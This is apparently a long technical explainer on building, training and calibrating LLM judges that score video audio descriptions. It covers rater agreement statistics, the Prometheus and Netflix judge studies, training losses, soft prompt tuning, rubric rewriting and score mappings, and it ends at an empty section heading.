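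In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), three people rated search results for engineering documents as 0, 1 or 2. Two pairs of raters agreed exactly on 76.7% and 77.2% of the results, but their kappas were 0.51 and 0.36. A team should therefore report both exact agreement and kappa, along with how often each rater used each score.

Quadratic-weighted kappa suits five-level scores better than plain kappa, which counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. The quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

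Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation looks for a straight-line relationship, and Spearman's compares only the rankings. Both run from −1 to 1. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the scores, ignoring direction:

MAE = (|judge₁ − expert₁| + … + |judgeₙ − expertₙ|) / n

A judge can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the experts give five descriptions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.

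| | Scores | Exact agreement | Correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Judge B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 20% | undefined | 1.0 |

Judge A always scores descriptions one point too high, so the team can correct it by subtracting one. Judge B's scores don't separate good descriptions from bad ones, yet it has the same mean absolute error and better exact agreement than Judge A.

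The experts' agreement with each other needs to be measured before anyone scores a judge against their ratings. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.17 between a non-expert and a professional annotation team who labelled 90 items on astronomy research. Two leading AI models reached 0.60 with each other on the same items, so anyone who looked only at the models' agreement might have thought the labels were reliable. The paper recommends using fewer labels, with criteria that people can check, and requiring a measured level of human agreement before testing any judge.

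Agreement can also vary by dimension. The sighted raters in Venugopalan and colleagues' study had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for timing, but about 0.54 for coverage and 0.55 for accuracy. The timing question included a suggested tolerance of three to five seconds, while for accuracy, raters judged whether "some" or "most" of the information was accurate. The vaguer wording may explain part of the difference, which is a good reason to define accuracy levels by counting errors, as the team's rubric does.

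### Netflix's benchmark and the live defect rate

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix built a rated set for a different kind of short text, which tells members why a title might appeal to them. For example, a text might compare the title's tone with something the member has watched. People label each text pass or fail on several criteria.

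When Netflix's online experiments began, the set contained about 900 labelled explanations, and about 54% were failures. The company's writing experts wrote some as deliberately bad examples, a language model wrote others as borderline cases, and the rest came from the system that generates the explanations. Each failure has a written reason, which Netflix later used to tune the judge's rubric, because a judge can correctly reject a text for the wrong reason.

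Failures are much rarer in the generator's normal output. Netflix collected extra ones because measuring how well a judge catches bad texts requires enough of them. The 54% reflects how people assembled the set, so it doesn't estimate how often the generator fails. Similarly, the share of these texts that a judge rejects doesn't estimate the share it would reject in normal output.

Suppose a judge rejects 90% of bad texts and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones.

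| | Benchmark | Live output |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that are really bad | 54% | 5% |
| Texts the judge rejects | 0.54 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.1 = 53% | 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% |
| Rejected texts that are really bad | 91% | 32% |

The same judge is nearly always right when it rejects a benchmark item, but two out of three of its rejections of live output are wrong. Even the 90% may not hold for live output, because failures that experts invent can be easier or harder to spot than those the generator produces.

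Only a random sample of live output gives a direct estimate of the defect rate. The hypothetical team already has its experts rate 40 random descriptions in each cycle. If 5% of descriptions are bad, those 40 will contain only about two bad ones, far too few to test the judge. The team therefore needs a second collection with extra failures, and it should record how each description was chosen.

Netflix also added weekly samples of about 300 explanations during its tests. It deliberately covered each of the judge's possible decisions and favoured newer titles, so these weren't simple random samples. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict became the label. Kong and colleagues then scored the judge and each rater against that label. This comparison slightly favours the raters, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority.

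### When experts disagree

Some disagreement comes from faults in the items being rated. In *ORCA*, Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate AI answers to questions about audio recordings and to flag problems such as an incomplete question or a wrong reference answer. Agreement (alpha) was 0.59 for the ratings that the researchers discarded after reviewing the flags, and 0.82 for the rest. The team should look for such faults before attributing low agreement to differences of opinion.

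Other disagreement is real, and averaging the ratings hides it. Sedláček and colleagues give the example of two answers, one rated 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and the other 1, 3, 3, 5. The means are close, at 3.4 and 3.0, but the raters broadly agree on the first answer and are sharply divided on the second. The researchers trained a model to predict the spread of ratings as well as the mean, and it predicted more disagreement for questions that reviewers had flagged.

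How to combine the ratings depends on what the experts disagree about. Accuracy usually has a right answer, which a vote can miss. Suppose two describers give the oven description 4, and the third gives it 2 because it swaps the roles of the woman and the boy. The majority score is 4 and the mean is 3.3, but the third describer is right. The team should have all three watch the clip again with the written reasons in front of them, and record the agreed score next to the original ones.

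A majority vote works well for pass/fail decisions when no such check is possible. Do and colleagues used a similar rule for five-level scores, taking the score that at least two of their three experts gave, or the middle score if all three differed. For timing, where experts often differ by a single level, the mean keeps more information. If two describers give 4 and one gives 3, the majority score is 4 and the mean is 3.7.

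The team should keep the whole distribution of clarity ratings. If three blind viewers rate a description 2, 5 and 5, it may be clear to some listeners and confusing to others, but the mean of 4 would suggest that it was fairly clear to everyone.

Disagreement among raters also limits how closely a judge can match them. Psychias and Gao's four raters had an alpha of only 0.14. On average, a rater's choices matched those of the other three on 64.1% of pairs, while two AI models matched the raters on 65.6% and 67.4%. Requiring a judge to reach 90% agreement with each of these raters would set a standard far above the raters' agreement with each other. On the 57 pairs where all four raters agreed, every judge-based measure matched them more than 87% of the time.

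### Dividing the ratings

Forty ratings per cycle are too few to build a judge, so the team runs one larger collection. It uses 200 videos with three descriptions each: one from the current generator, one from an older version and one written by a person. The team then divides the 600 descriptions into four sets.

| Set | Videos | Descriptions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 120 | 360 | Teaching or adjusting the judge |
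| Tuning | 30 | 90 | Choosing between prompts, settings or trained versions |
| Final test | 30 | 90 | Measuring the finished judge |
| Anchor | 20 | 60 | Showing later whether a new judge version scores differently |

All three descriptions of a video must go into the same set. If one description of the oven clip is in the training set and another is in the final test, the judge may have learned from the experts' comments that the towel is blue and that the woman opens the oven. It can then use those details to score the test description correctly without interpreting the video, but they won't help it score descriptions of new clips.

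Dividing the descriptions at random would cause this problem for most test descriptions. With 60% of descriptions in training, about 84% of test descriptions (1 − 0.4²) would have at least one of their two companions there. Videos that share people and places carry the same risk, so the team should also keep episodes of a series together.

Psychias and Gao tested their description models on 17 lectures kept out of training. Sedláček and colleagues kept test questions out of training and also removed training examples that a language model had made by rewording answers to those questions. In a separate test, they held back all the answers from certain AI models to see whether their judge could handle a style it hadn't been trained on. The team could hold back one generator's descriptions in the same way, because its own generator will keep changing.

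The sets don't all need the same number of raters. If three describers scored all 600 descriptions at five minutes per rating, the work would take 150 hours. If one describer scored each training description and three scored each of the rest, it would take 90 hours. The extra ratings are most valuable in the final test and anchor sets, where an expert's mistake would look like a mistake by the judge.

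The team doesn't use the final test set until it has finished choosing the judge. If the team looks at the results, changes the prompt and tests again on the same 90 descriptions, it has started tuning the judge to them and needs new videos for an unbiased test.

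## Training a judge to apply a custom rubric

The judge has to score descriptions the way the team's experts scored the 360 training descriptions. The simplest approach is to put the rubric in a prompt for a strong general model. The alternative is fine-tuning, which continues an existing model's training on new examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model to follow any rubric it receives, or to apply one rubric the way a particular group of experts does. A judge that is good at following rubrics in general can still disagree with the experts in a specialist field.

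Kim, Shin and colleagues introduced the general method in *Prometheus* (2023). They wanted an open model that could replace GPT-4 as a judge, because GPT-4 was expensive and OpenAI could update it at any time.

### Building Prometheus

Kim and colleagues created the training data in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand. Each had a criterion and a description of every score from 1 to 5.
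2. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 rubrics. Each request showed it four of the originals, picked at random, and asked for a new one. GPT-4 also paraphrased the new rubrics so that the judge wouldn't depend on particular wording.
3. GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, or 20,000 in total. Each came with a reference answer that deserved a 5.
4. For every instruction, GPT-4 wrote five responses, one for each score, and feedback to justify each score. This produced 100,000 responses, with 20,000 at each score.

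The equal number of responses at each score stops the judge from learning that one score is usually a safe guess. The researchers also asked for responses of similar length at every score, so the judge couldn't infer the score from length.

Each request gave GPT-4 a score and asked it to write a response that would earn that score. A response labelled 2 is therefore GPT-4's attempt to write a 2, not a finished response that it then graded. No expert scored any of this material.

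The researchers used the data to fine-tune Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, in versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The prompt has five parts:

- a task description, which asks for feedback based strictly on the rubric, then a whole-number score from 1 to 5, and nothing else
- the instruction that the response is answering
- the response to score
- the reference answer
- the rubric, with its criterion and the description of each score

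The model writes the feedback, then a fixed marker, then the score. Without the marker, the output tended to break down. The researchers trained the model to predict only the feedback and score. When they also trained it to predict the prompt, it became a poor judge.

### How well Prometheus scores

On 45 items, the 13-billion-parameter Prometheus had a correlation of 0.897 with human raters, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.94 for Prometheus's correlation, so the test can't show that Prometheus is better than GPT-4. The raters were crowd workers, and the researchers left out mathematics and coding questions.

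Kim and colleagues also measured agreement with GPT-4 on a larger set of responses. The table compares Prometheus with the model it started from and with GPT-4 scoring the same responses.

| Test material | Llama-2-Chat 13B | Prometheus 13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rubrics, generated like the training data | 0.450 | 0.860 | 0.743 |
| Vicuna Bench (chatbot questions) | 0.211 | 0.466 | 0.925 |
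| MT-Bench (chatbot questions) | −0.020 | 0.473 | 0.952 |
| FLASK Eval (12 fixed rubrics) | 0.265 | 0.467 | 0.835 |

On the new rubrics, Prometheus matched the labels better than GPT-4 did. Each label was the score GPT-4 had been prompted to write a response for, and Prometheus had probably learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes a deliberate 2 or 4. On the other three tests, real chatbots wrote the responses and GPT-4 graded them to produce the labels, and Prometheus's correlation fell by almost half. The researchers suggest another reason for the drop: their training instructions were long and detailed, while the benchmark questions were short. Either explanation should worry a team whose generator makes unintended mistakes in a kind of text that Prometheus was not trained on.

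Kim and colleagues then removed one component at a time from the smaller model.

| Version of Prometheus 7B | New rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Trained on scores without feedback | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.626 | 0.349 |

The reference answer mattered most, presumably because the judge could compare two texts instead of working out the right answer itself. The team has human descriptions for its 200 collected videos but won't have them for the new videos in each cycle, so it has to train its judge without references.

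The researchers also trained a second Llama model on 30,000 examples from FLASK, using the same 12 rubrics as the FLASK test. It beat Prometheus on that test (0.517 to 0.467) but did worse on Vicuna Bench (0.307 to 0.466). This result is more encouraging for the team, which scores the same four dimensions every month and so has more use for a judge that applies one rubric well than for one that can apply a thousand.

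### Adding pairwise judgments and images

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) built Prometheus 2, a judge that can both score a single response and compare two. The five responses to each instruction form ten pairs, so the original data yielded 200,000 comparisons. The existing scores determined which response in each pair was better, and GPT-4 wrote new feedback comparing the two.

Training one model on both kinds of example worked badly. The researchers instead trained two copies of the same base model, one on single scores and one on pairs, and then combined their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the simplest version, every weight in the final model is an average:

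merged weight = α × single-score weight + (1 − α) × pairwise weight

With α at 0.5, weights of 0.20 and 0.30 merge into 0.25. The published models use a more elaborate variant of this average. With Mixtral-8x7B as the base model, the merged judge's single scores had an average correlation with GPT-4's of 0.670 over three benchmarks, compared with 0.625 for a judge trained on single scores alone and 0.595 for one trained on both kinds of example at once. Merging two copies trained on the same kind of example didn't help, so the benefit seems to come from combining the two tasks. The researchers say they can't fully explain the benefit.

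On FLASK, which also has human scores, the Mixtral version of Prometheus 2 had a correlation of 0.555 with those scores, compared with 0.449 for the original Prometheus and 0.679 for GPT-4. Some of the gain over the original came from a better starting model. Without judge training, Mixtral reached 0.420, while Llama-2-Chat 13B, the original's starting model, reached 0.263. Kim and colleagues warn that Prometheus 2 can only score from 1 to 5 or choose between two responses. If the team merged its rubric's five levels into three, it couldn't rely on a new prompt alone to adapt the judge.

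*Prometheus-Vision* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied the original method to answers about images. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, expanded 50 hand-written rubrics to 15,000, three for each of 5,000 images. It then wrote 30,000 instructions and 150,000 responses with feedback, again with equal numbers of responses at each score. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, on this data.

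The human test again had 45 items, 15 from each of three benchmarks. The paper's results section reports a correlation with human scores of 0.870 on the paper's own kind of data and 0.639 on LLaVA-Bench, but the introduction reports 0.786 for LLaVA-Bench. The discrepancy matters little because, with only 15 items, a correlation of 0.639 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.87. The training data contains no video or narration, so a judge can't learn anything about timing from it.

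### Turning expert ratings into training examples

A judge trained on GPT-4's labels learns GPT-4's standard. To learn the describers' standard, it needs examples that they scored. The team makes one example for each description and dimension, such as this one for accuracy:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | The video, its transcript, the accuracy rubric and the description "A boy opens a smoking oven. A woman waves a towel at the alarm." |
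| Reason to learn | "The woman opens the oven and the boy waves the towel. The description swaps them, which is a major error, but it gets the kitchen emergency right." |
| Score to learn | 2 |

Scoring 360 descriptions on four dimensions gives 1,440 examples, but these cover only 120 videos. The experts gave reasons only for scores below 5, so the team adds a standard sentence for the rest, such as "Every statement is true of the video." Without these sentences, the judge would have no examples of how to explain a score of 5.

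The team can't request equal numbers of examples at each score, as Kim and colleagues did. If most of its descriptions get 4 or 5 for accuracy, a judge can do fairly well by always answering 4. Kim and colleagues had the same problem with the FLASK data, where most responses scored 5, and they discarded more than half the examples to even out the scores. Doing the same with the team's 360 descriptions would leave fewer than 180, which is too few. The team can instead show the judge examples of the rarer scores more often, but repetition makes those examples easier to memorise.

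The judge could also learn to reward prose that sounds human without checking it against the video, because people wrote one third of the descriptions and these will usually score higher than the older generator's output. To prevent this, the team can take some accurate human descriptions and swap who does what. Under the rubric, such a description scores at most 2 for accuracy, however well it reads. An expert should still check these edited examples, since a careless swap can produce a sentence that happens to be true.

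### Text loss and numerical loss

During training, a loss function measures how wrong the model's output is, and the training process changes the weights to reduce it. Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or single digits, and they assign a probability to each possible next token. The standard loss for text, called cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the correct token:

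text loss = −log P(expert's score)

This treats every wrong score alike. Suppose the experts gave a description a score of 2, and two judges each assign that score a probability of 0.5. One puts the remaining probability on 3 and the other on 5, but both judges are treated the same.

| Remaining probability | Text loss | Expected score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 3 | 0.69 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 | 0.25 |
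| On 5 | 0.69 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 | 2.25 |

The text loss is the same whether the judge confuses a 2 with a 3 or with a 5, although the second mistake is much worse. A numerical loss fixes this by comparing the expert's score with the judge's expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probabilities the judge assigns to them.

The expected score is also useful after training. If a judge assigns 0.1 to a score of 2, 0.5 to 3 and 0.4 to 4, it would normally return 3, but its expected score is 3.3. Fractional scores can reveal small differences between descriptions that would otherwise all get a 3. Calculating them requires token probabilities, which a team can get from any model it runs itself but not from some providers' interfaces.

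A numerical loss has a weakness of its own. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 has an expected score of 3, so it incurs no loss on a description that deserves a 3. It also gives the judge no practice at writing reasons. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, therefore combine the two losses:

loss = λ × (expected score − correct score)² − log P(reason and score)

The number λ sets the weight of the numerical part, and a value of 1 worked well. *REAL* (2026) makes the same criticism of text loss and extends the numerical approach to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs.

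Chiang and colleagues tested these choices by training Mistral-7B on the Prometheus data and measuring its average correlation with the scores in four benchmarks.

| Loss | Reasons used in training | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 0.488 |
| Text | GPT-4's | 0.557 |
| Numerical | None | 0.623 |
| Combined | GPT-4's | 0.556 |
| Combined | The model's own | 0.650 |

The last row requires two rounds of training. In the first, the model learns from GPT-4's reasons and scores. It then writes its own reasons and scores for all the training items. The researchers replace its scores with GPT-4's and train a fresh copy of Mistral on the result. Because the scores still come from GPT-4, the experiment shows how to learn a set of scores efficiently, but not whether an expert would agree with them.

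### Overfitting with few ratings

Chiang and colleagues also found out why GPT-4's reasons had helped so little with the combined loss. After the first round, the model had apparently memorised the reasons it was trained on and couldn't score as well without them. Its typical error on its training items was only 0.12 points when it could read GPT-4's reasons, but 0.63 when it had to write its own. After the second round, the error was 0.45 in both cases.

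The team's judge could memorise the describers' comments in the same way, and more easily, because the team has 1,440 training examples and TRACT had about 100,000. Training error therefore doesn't show how good the judge is. After each pass through the training data, the team should have the judge write its own reasons and scores for the 90 tuning descriptions, and stop training when its scores no longer get closer to the experts'. The team can also limit how much the model changes by using LoRA, as Chiang and colleagues did. This common method leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices.

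A trained judge's improvement on one dimension can hide a loss on another. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares 27 trained judges with human raters on rubrics for community health. Fine-tuning improved the judges' accuracy scores, but it also spread those scores more than twice as widely as the human scores and made the completeness scores worse. Only the judges that also saw examples rated by people improved on every dimension. Completeness is close to what the team calls coverage, so the team should check each dimension separately before accepting a trained judge.

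### Training 32 vectors and leaving the model alone

Soft prompt tuning changes even less of the model. A language model converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers that its later layers process. Soft prompt tuning places a few new vectors in front of the prompt and trains only those. They work like extra instructions, but they don't correspond to any words.

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a judge to match the scores of a group of human raters. The data came from conversations with online-shopping chatbots. Three people had rated each reply for bias, toxicity and personalisation on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 was best. The researchers rounded the mean rating to a whole number and trained the judge to produce that number without an explanation. They used 9,615 replies for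 training and 1,941 for testing.

The judges were two Qwen and two Llama models with 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters. Each model got 32 trained vectors per dimension. In the largest Llama model, each vector contains 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers per dimension and leaves the model's 8 billion parameters unchanged.

Agreement with the human ratings rose in all 12 combinations of model and dimension. For the smallest Qwen model, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity went from −0.754 to 0.735. That gain reflects the poor starting point more than the method. The untrained model gave nearly every reply a 1 or 2 for toxicity, while most human ratings were 4 or 5. Much of the problem was that the model applied the scale incorrectly, which better instructions could also fix. When the researchers replaced their short rubric with the longer guideline written for the human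 raters, alpha for toxicity in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from −0.398 to 0.757 without any training. The trained vectors still did better than the longer guideline, but by a much smaller margin than over the short rubric.

Janusko and colleagues found that random, untrained vectors usually did worse than trained ones, so the gain didn't come merely from disturbing the prompt. The toxicity vectors also improved agreement on ToxiGen, a separate set of 940 rated texts, where the larger Qwen model reached an alpha of 0.619. But the researchers chose the better of two starting points for each judge using its test results, so the published figures are somewhat too favourable. They didn't compare the method with LoRA.

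The researchers also trained the vectors without the written rubric. The larger Qwen model then agreed with the human ratings slightly better than before, although the researchers had also changed how they read out its score. The vectors evidently contained enough information to replace the rubric. This suggests that if a team later edits its rubric, a judge that no longer depends on the wording may keep applying the old standard until the team retrains it.

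Soft prompts suit a team that expects to recalibrate often, since each set of vectors is small and easy to store. The vectors are trained for one model, and Janusko and colleagues didn't test whether they work with another. The team would also need a different training target if it wanted written reasons.

### Training without expert labels

Expert ratings are scarce, so some researchers create errors deliberately and train the judge to find them. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyAudio-Judge*, did this for generated speech, sound effects and music. Their judge checks whether a recording matches the written instruction behind it. One model splits the instruction into yes-or-no checks, and the judge answers each after listening to the recording. For each check, the researchers compare the raw values, z, that the judge gives to the tokens "yes" and "no":

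P(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The final score is the average of P(yes) over all the checks. Suppose a similar judge watched the oven clip and assigned 0.10 to "a boy opens the oven", 0.95 to "the oven is smoking", 0.20 to "a woman waves a towel" and 0.95 to "the towel is near the alarm". The score would be (0.10 + 0.95 + 0.20 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.55. The two low values point to the swapped roles, but the team would still need its rule that a major error limits the score.

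Li and colleagues built 105,000 training examples by pairing recordings with correct captions and with captions they had swapped or altered. A language model then used the original and altered captions to label which checks should fail. It did not have access to the recordings, so the labels depend on the original captions being right.

The training had two stages. The judge first learned to copy the labelled answers and reasons. It then practised on 8,454 harder examples and received rewards, mainly for answering individual checks correctly. The researchers measured accuracy at each stage on a balanced test of matching and mismatched pairs, where guessing would give 50%. These are the results for the Chinese instructions:

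| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, one overall verdict | 65.3% |
| Untrained model, separate checks | 76.7% |
| After learning from labelled examples | 84.0% |
| After practice with rewards | 85.3% |

Separate checks improved accuracy by 11 points before any training, so the team should try them before it pays for fine-tuning. On PAM, an outside set of audio clips with human ratings, the judge's correlation of 0.614 was the highest of the methods tested but still moderate. That result is much less impressive than its 85% accuracy on errors that the researchers built in the same way as the training errors.

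Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, had Llama-3.2-11B, an open vision-language model, create its own training data. For captions and other long answers, the model wrote a response to an image and then a version with deliberate errors, such as a wrong colour or number. It then judged which version was better and explained why. The researchers kept the explanation only if the model preferred the original whichever version came first. They fine-tuned the model on these explanations and repeated the process four times. For questions with short answers, the model answered each question 16 times, and the researchers treated the most common answer as correct.

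Accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of judges for image-based answers, rose from 38.3% to 53.8% in the paper's results table, though the abstract gives 51%. On the part of the test about invented details, it rose from 30.4% to 51.4%. But on NoCaps, a set of image captions within a second benchmark, accuracy at judging correctness fell from 58% to 52%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the NoCaps images are more varied than the training images. NoCaps is the part of their test that most resembles the team's work, so the overall gain is weak evidence that the method would help with descriptions.

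The method also assumes that the original response is better than the altered one. If the model mistakes a woman for a man, both versions will probably repeat the error, and the training can't correct it. The team can use artificial errors to give its judge practice at checking the video, but it needs expert ratings to train the judge on where experts draw the line between a 2 and a 3.

### Trained judges and prompted frontier models

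Small trained judges can beat much larger prompted models, as these comparisons show.

| Trained judge | Source of training labels | Result | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B with soft prompts (Janusko and colleagues) | 9,615 replies rated by people | Higher agreement on all three dimensions | GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra |
| AnyAudio-Judge (Li and colleagues) | 105,000 examples labelled by models | 85.3% on Chinese instructions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80.0% |
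| Llama-3.2-11B (Lin and colleagues) | Examples made by the model itself | 53.8% on VL-RewardBench | GPT-4o, 62.4%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 53.6% |

The comparison by Janusko and colleagues is the most relevant, because it uses 2026 models and human ratings. But it is uneven, because the two GPT models received only the short rubric, and the longer guideline had greatly changed the untrained Qwen model's results. A fair test would give the GPT models that guideline too. The other two rows use older models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so they can't show how a small judge would compare with a current one. None of the comparisons includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

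AnyAudio-Judge's advantage also depends on the kind of error. On film soundtracks with artificially altered captions, it scored 90.6%, against 75.5% at best for Gemini. On generated speech, where Li and colleagues included real failures by the speech generators, Gemini was slightly ahead, by 81.4% to 80.2%. Gemini had helped to label those failures, which may have favoured it.

Prompted models are consistently weak at matching the preferences of particular people. *JudgeProfile* (2026) tests five recent models, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on pairs of responses. The models picked the preferred response in about 92% to 93% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, but they agreed with people in only 62% to 73% of cases on four collections of human preferences. Some of this disagreement comes from people disagreeing with each other, so training couldn't remove all of it.

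In *FrontierFinance* (2026), which covers long financial tasks, adding a detailed rubric to the prompt raised a judge's correlation with human experts from 0.20 to 0.62, but the judge still scored AI-written work higher than the experts did. That kind of consistent leniency may not need fine-tuning, since a score mapping can correct it afterwards.

Do and colleagues' results favour prompted models for audio description, and none of the trained judges in the table scored video descriptions. Janusko and colleagues also had 27 times as many rated texts as the team has. The team therefore starts with a prompted frontier model, which sees the full rubric and checks one dimension at a time. It also fine-tunes a smaller open model and compares both with the experts on the 90 tuning descriptions. If both are about equally close to the experts, the smaller model has one clear advantage for monthly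 tracking because the team can keep its weights unchanged for as long as it likes.

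## Adjusting a judge without retraining it

The team can bring its prompted judge closer to the experts without changing the model's weights, either by rewriting the judge's rubric or by converting its scores. A new rubric can change which of two descriptions the judge scores higher. A conversion uses only the score, so it can correct a judge that always scores half a point too high, but not one that misses swapped roles.

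### Rewriting the rubric from the judge's mistakes

Kong and colleagues call their method Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning. A language model rewrites the rubric after reading the cases where Netflix's judge and the human raters differed. The researchers run it separately for each of three pass/fail criteria, starting from the guidelines that the company's writing experts gave the raters. The rest of the prompt doesn't change. Each round has five steps:

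1. The judge labels the training and validation examples using the current rubric and gives a reason for each label.
2. The program calculates a weighted score on the validation examples and saves the rubric if it is the best so far. If every measure has reached its target, the process stops.
3. The program collects the examples that the judge labelled wrongly.
4. A second model reads the examples that both the judge and the raters failed, and picks out those where the judge's reason doesn't match the human one.
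5. A third model reads both groups of examples and writes a new rubric.

After a fixed number of rounds, the program returns the best rubric it saved, which may not be the last one.

The fourth step catches correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons. Suppose the judge fails the swapped oven description because it doesn't mention the woman's red apron. The label is right, but the judge would pass the next description with swapped roles if it mentioned the apron. Wrong reasons do extra harm at Netflix, which sends the judge's reasons to the generator as revision instructions.

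The weighted score combines three measures:

score = 3 × (bad texts rejected / all bad texts) + (good texts passed / all good texts) + (bad texts rejected for the right reason / all bad texts)

Catching bad texts counts three times as much because a bad text that passes reaches Netflix members, while a good text that fails only goes back for revision or gets dropped. The weights can change which rubric wins. Here are two invented rubrics, tested on 50 bad descriptions and 50 good ones:

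| | Rubric A | Rubric B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad descriptions rejected | 40 | 45 |
| Rejected for the right reason | 30 | 38 |
| Good descriptions passed | 46 | 40 |
| Correct labels in total | 86 | 85 |
| Weighted score | 3 × 0.80 + 0.92 + 0.60 = 3.92 | 3 × 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.76 = 4.26 |

Rubric A gets more labels right, but rubric B scores clearly better when errors are weighted. A team that deletes every rejected description without review might prefer A, and should choose its own weights.

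### Whether the reasons help

Kong and colleagues compared their method with an otherwise identical one that looked only at wrong labels. They ran both methods eight times for each criterion, reshuffling the examples into training, validation and test sets each time.

On the first criterion, using the reasons improved the judge's ability to catch bad texts more than using labels alone did, but the judge passed fewer good ones. On the second, the original rubric already scored close to the maximum, and the methods did equally well. The difference was clearest on the third, where every rewrite based on labels alone made the judge much worse at catching bad texts, so the program fell back on essentially the original rubric. With the reasons, the judge caught more bad texts, gave the right reason more often and passed slightly more good texts.

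This is good evidence that reasons help when a rubric has room to improve, although it comes from one company and one kind of text. Netflix keeps the three criteria confidential, so it's hard to tell how closely they resemble accuracy or coverage. Kong and colleagues also didn't compare their method with general-purpose prompt optimisers.

The method depends on the model that compares reasons. To test that model, trained raters read 300 pairs of reasons for texts that both the judge and a person had failed. The model agreed with the raters on whether the two reasons matched in 98.6% of pairs, or all but about four. Comparing two written reasons is much easier than judging a text, so this figure doesn't measure how well the judge itself works. The figure also depends on the mix of pairs, since a model that always answered "agree" would score 90% if the reasons agreed in 90% of them. The judge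 and the comparison model come from the same family, so they may make the same mistakes.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether a team could skip human labels by clarifying the parts of the rubric on which several judge models disagree. With five judges from three providers on three benchmarks, the clarified rubrics made the judges agree more with each other but not with people. A clearer rule can still be wrong, so a team needs experts' ratings to check it.

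The team can use the Netflix method on its 360 training descriptions and choose between rubrics on the 90 tuning descriptions. For accuracy, it could count a score of 1 or 2 as a failure. If 18 of the tuning descriptions fail, catching one more adds 3/18 = 0.17 to the weighted score, or 0.22 if the reason is also right, so a difference of that size is weak evidence that one rubric is better. A describer should also read the new rubric before the team adopts it, because the model that writes it may add rules that fit only a few training clips.

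### Four score mappings

A score mapping converts a raw judge score, j, into an estimate of the expert score, h. These are the usual choices:

| Mapping | Formula | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | f(j) = j + (mean of h − mean of j) | A judge that is too high or too low by the same amount everywhere |
| Linear | f(j) = a + b × j | A constant error, and scores that are too spread out or too bunched |
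| Isotonic | The non-decreasing f with the smallest sum of (h − f(j))² | Errors of any shape, as long as a higher judge score never means a lower expert score |
| Quantile | f(j) = the expert score at the same percentile as j | A distribution of scores that differs from the experts' |

For the linear mapping, ordinary least squares gives the slope and intercept:

b = Σ(j − mean of j)(h − mean of h) / Σ(j − mean of j)²

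a = mean of h − b × mean of j

Suppose the team fits this to its clarity ratings and gets 0.3 + 0.8 × judge score. A judge score of 4.0 becomes 0.3 + 0.8 × 4.0 = 3.5. A 5 becomes 4.3 and a 1 becomes 1.1, so the judge's scores were 0.7 points too high at the top of the scale and 0.1 too low at the bottom, and adding the same constant to every score could not correct both errors.

An isotonic mapping starts from the average expert score at each judge score and merges neighbouring groups whose averages are in the wrong order. Suppose the experts average 2.4 on the ten descriptions that the judge scored 2, and 2.2 on the twenty it scored 3. The mapping gives both groups (10 × 2.4 + 20 × 2.2) / 30 = 2.27. This is a sensible estimate, but the adjusted scores no longer distinguish descriptions the judge scored 2 from those it scored 3.

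A quantile mapping matches percentiles. If 40% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower and 40% of the experts' scores are 3 or lower, a 4 becomes a 3. The formula is f(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)), where F_J(j) is the share of judge scores at or below j and F_H⁻¹ turns a share back into an expert score. With whole-number scores, the match can be poor. If the judge gives 60% of descriptions a 5 and the experts give only 20% a 5, the formula still turns every judge 5 into an expert 5, because it cannot split identical scores. Fractional scores calculated from token probabilities reduce this problem.

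### Matching the average, each score or the distribution

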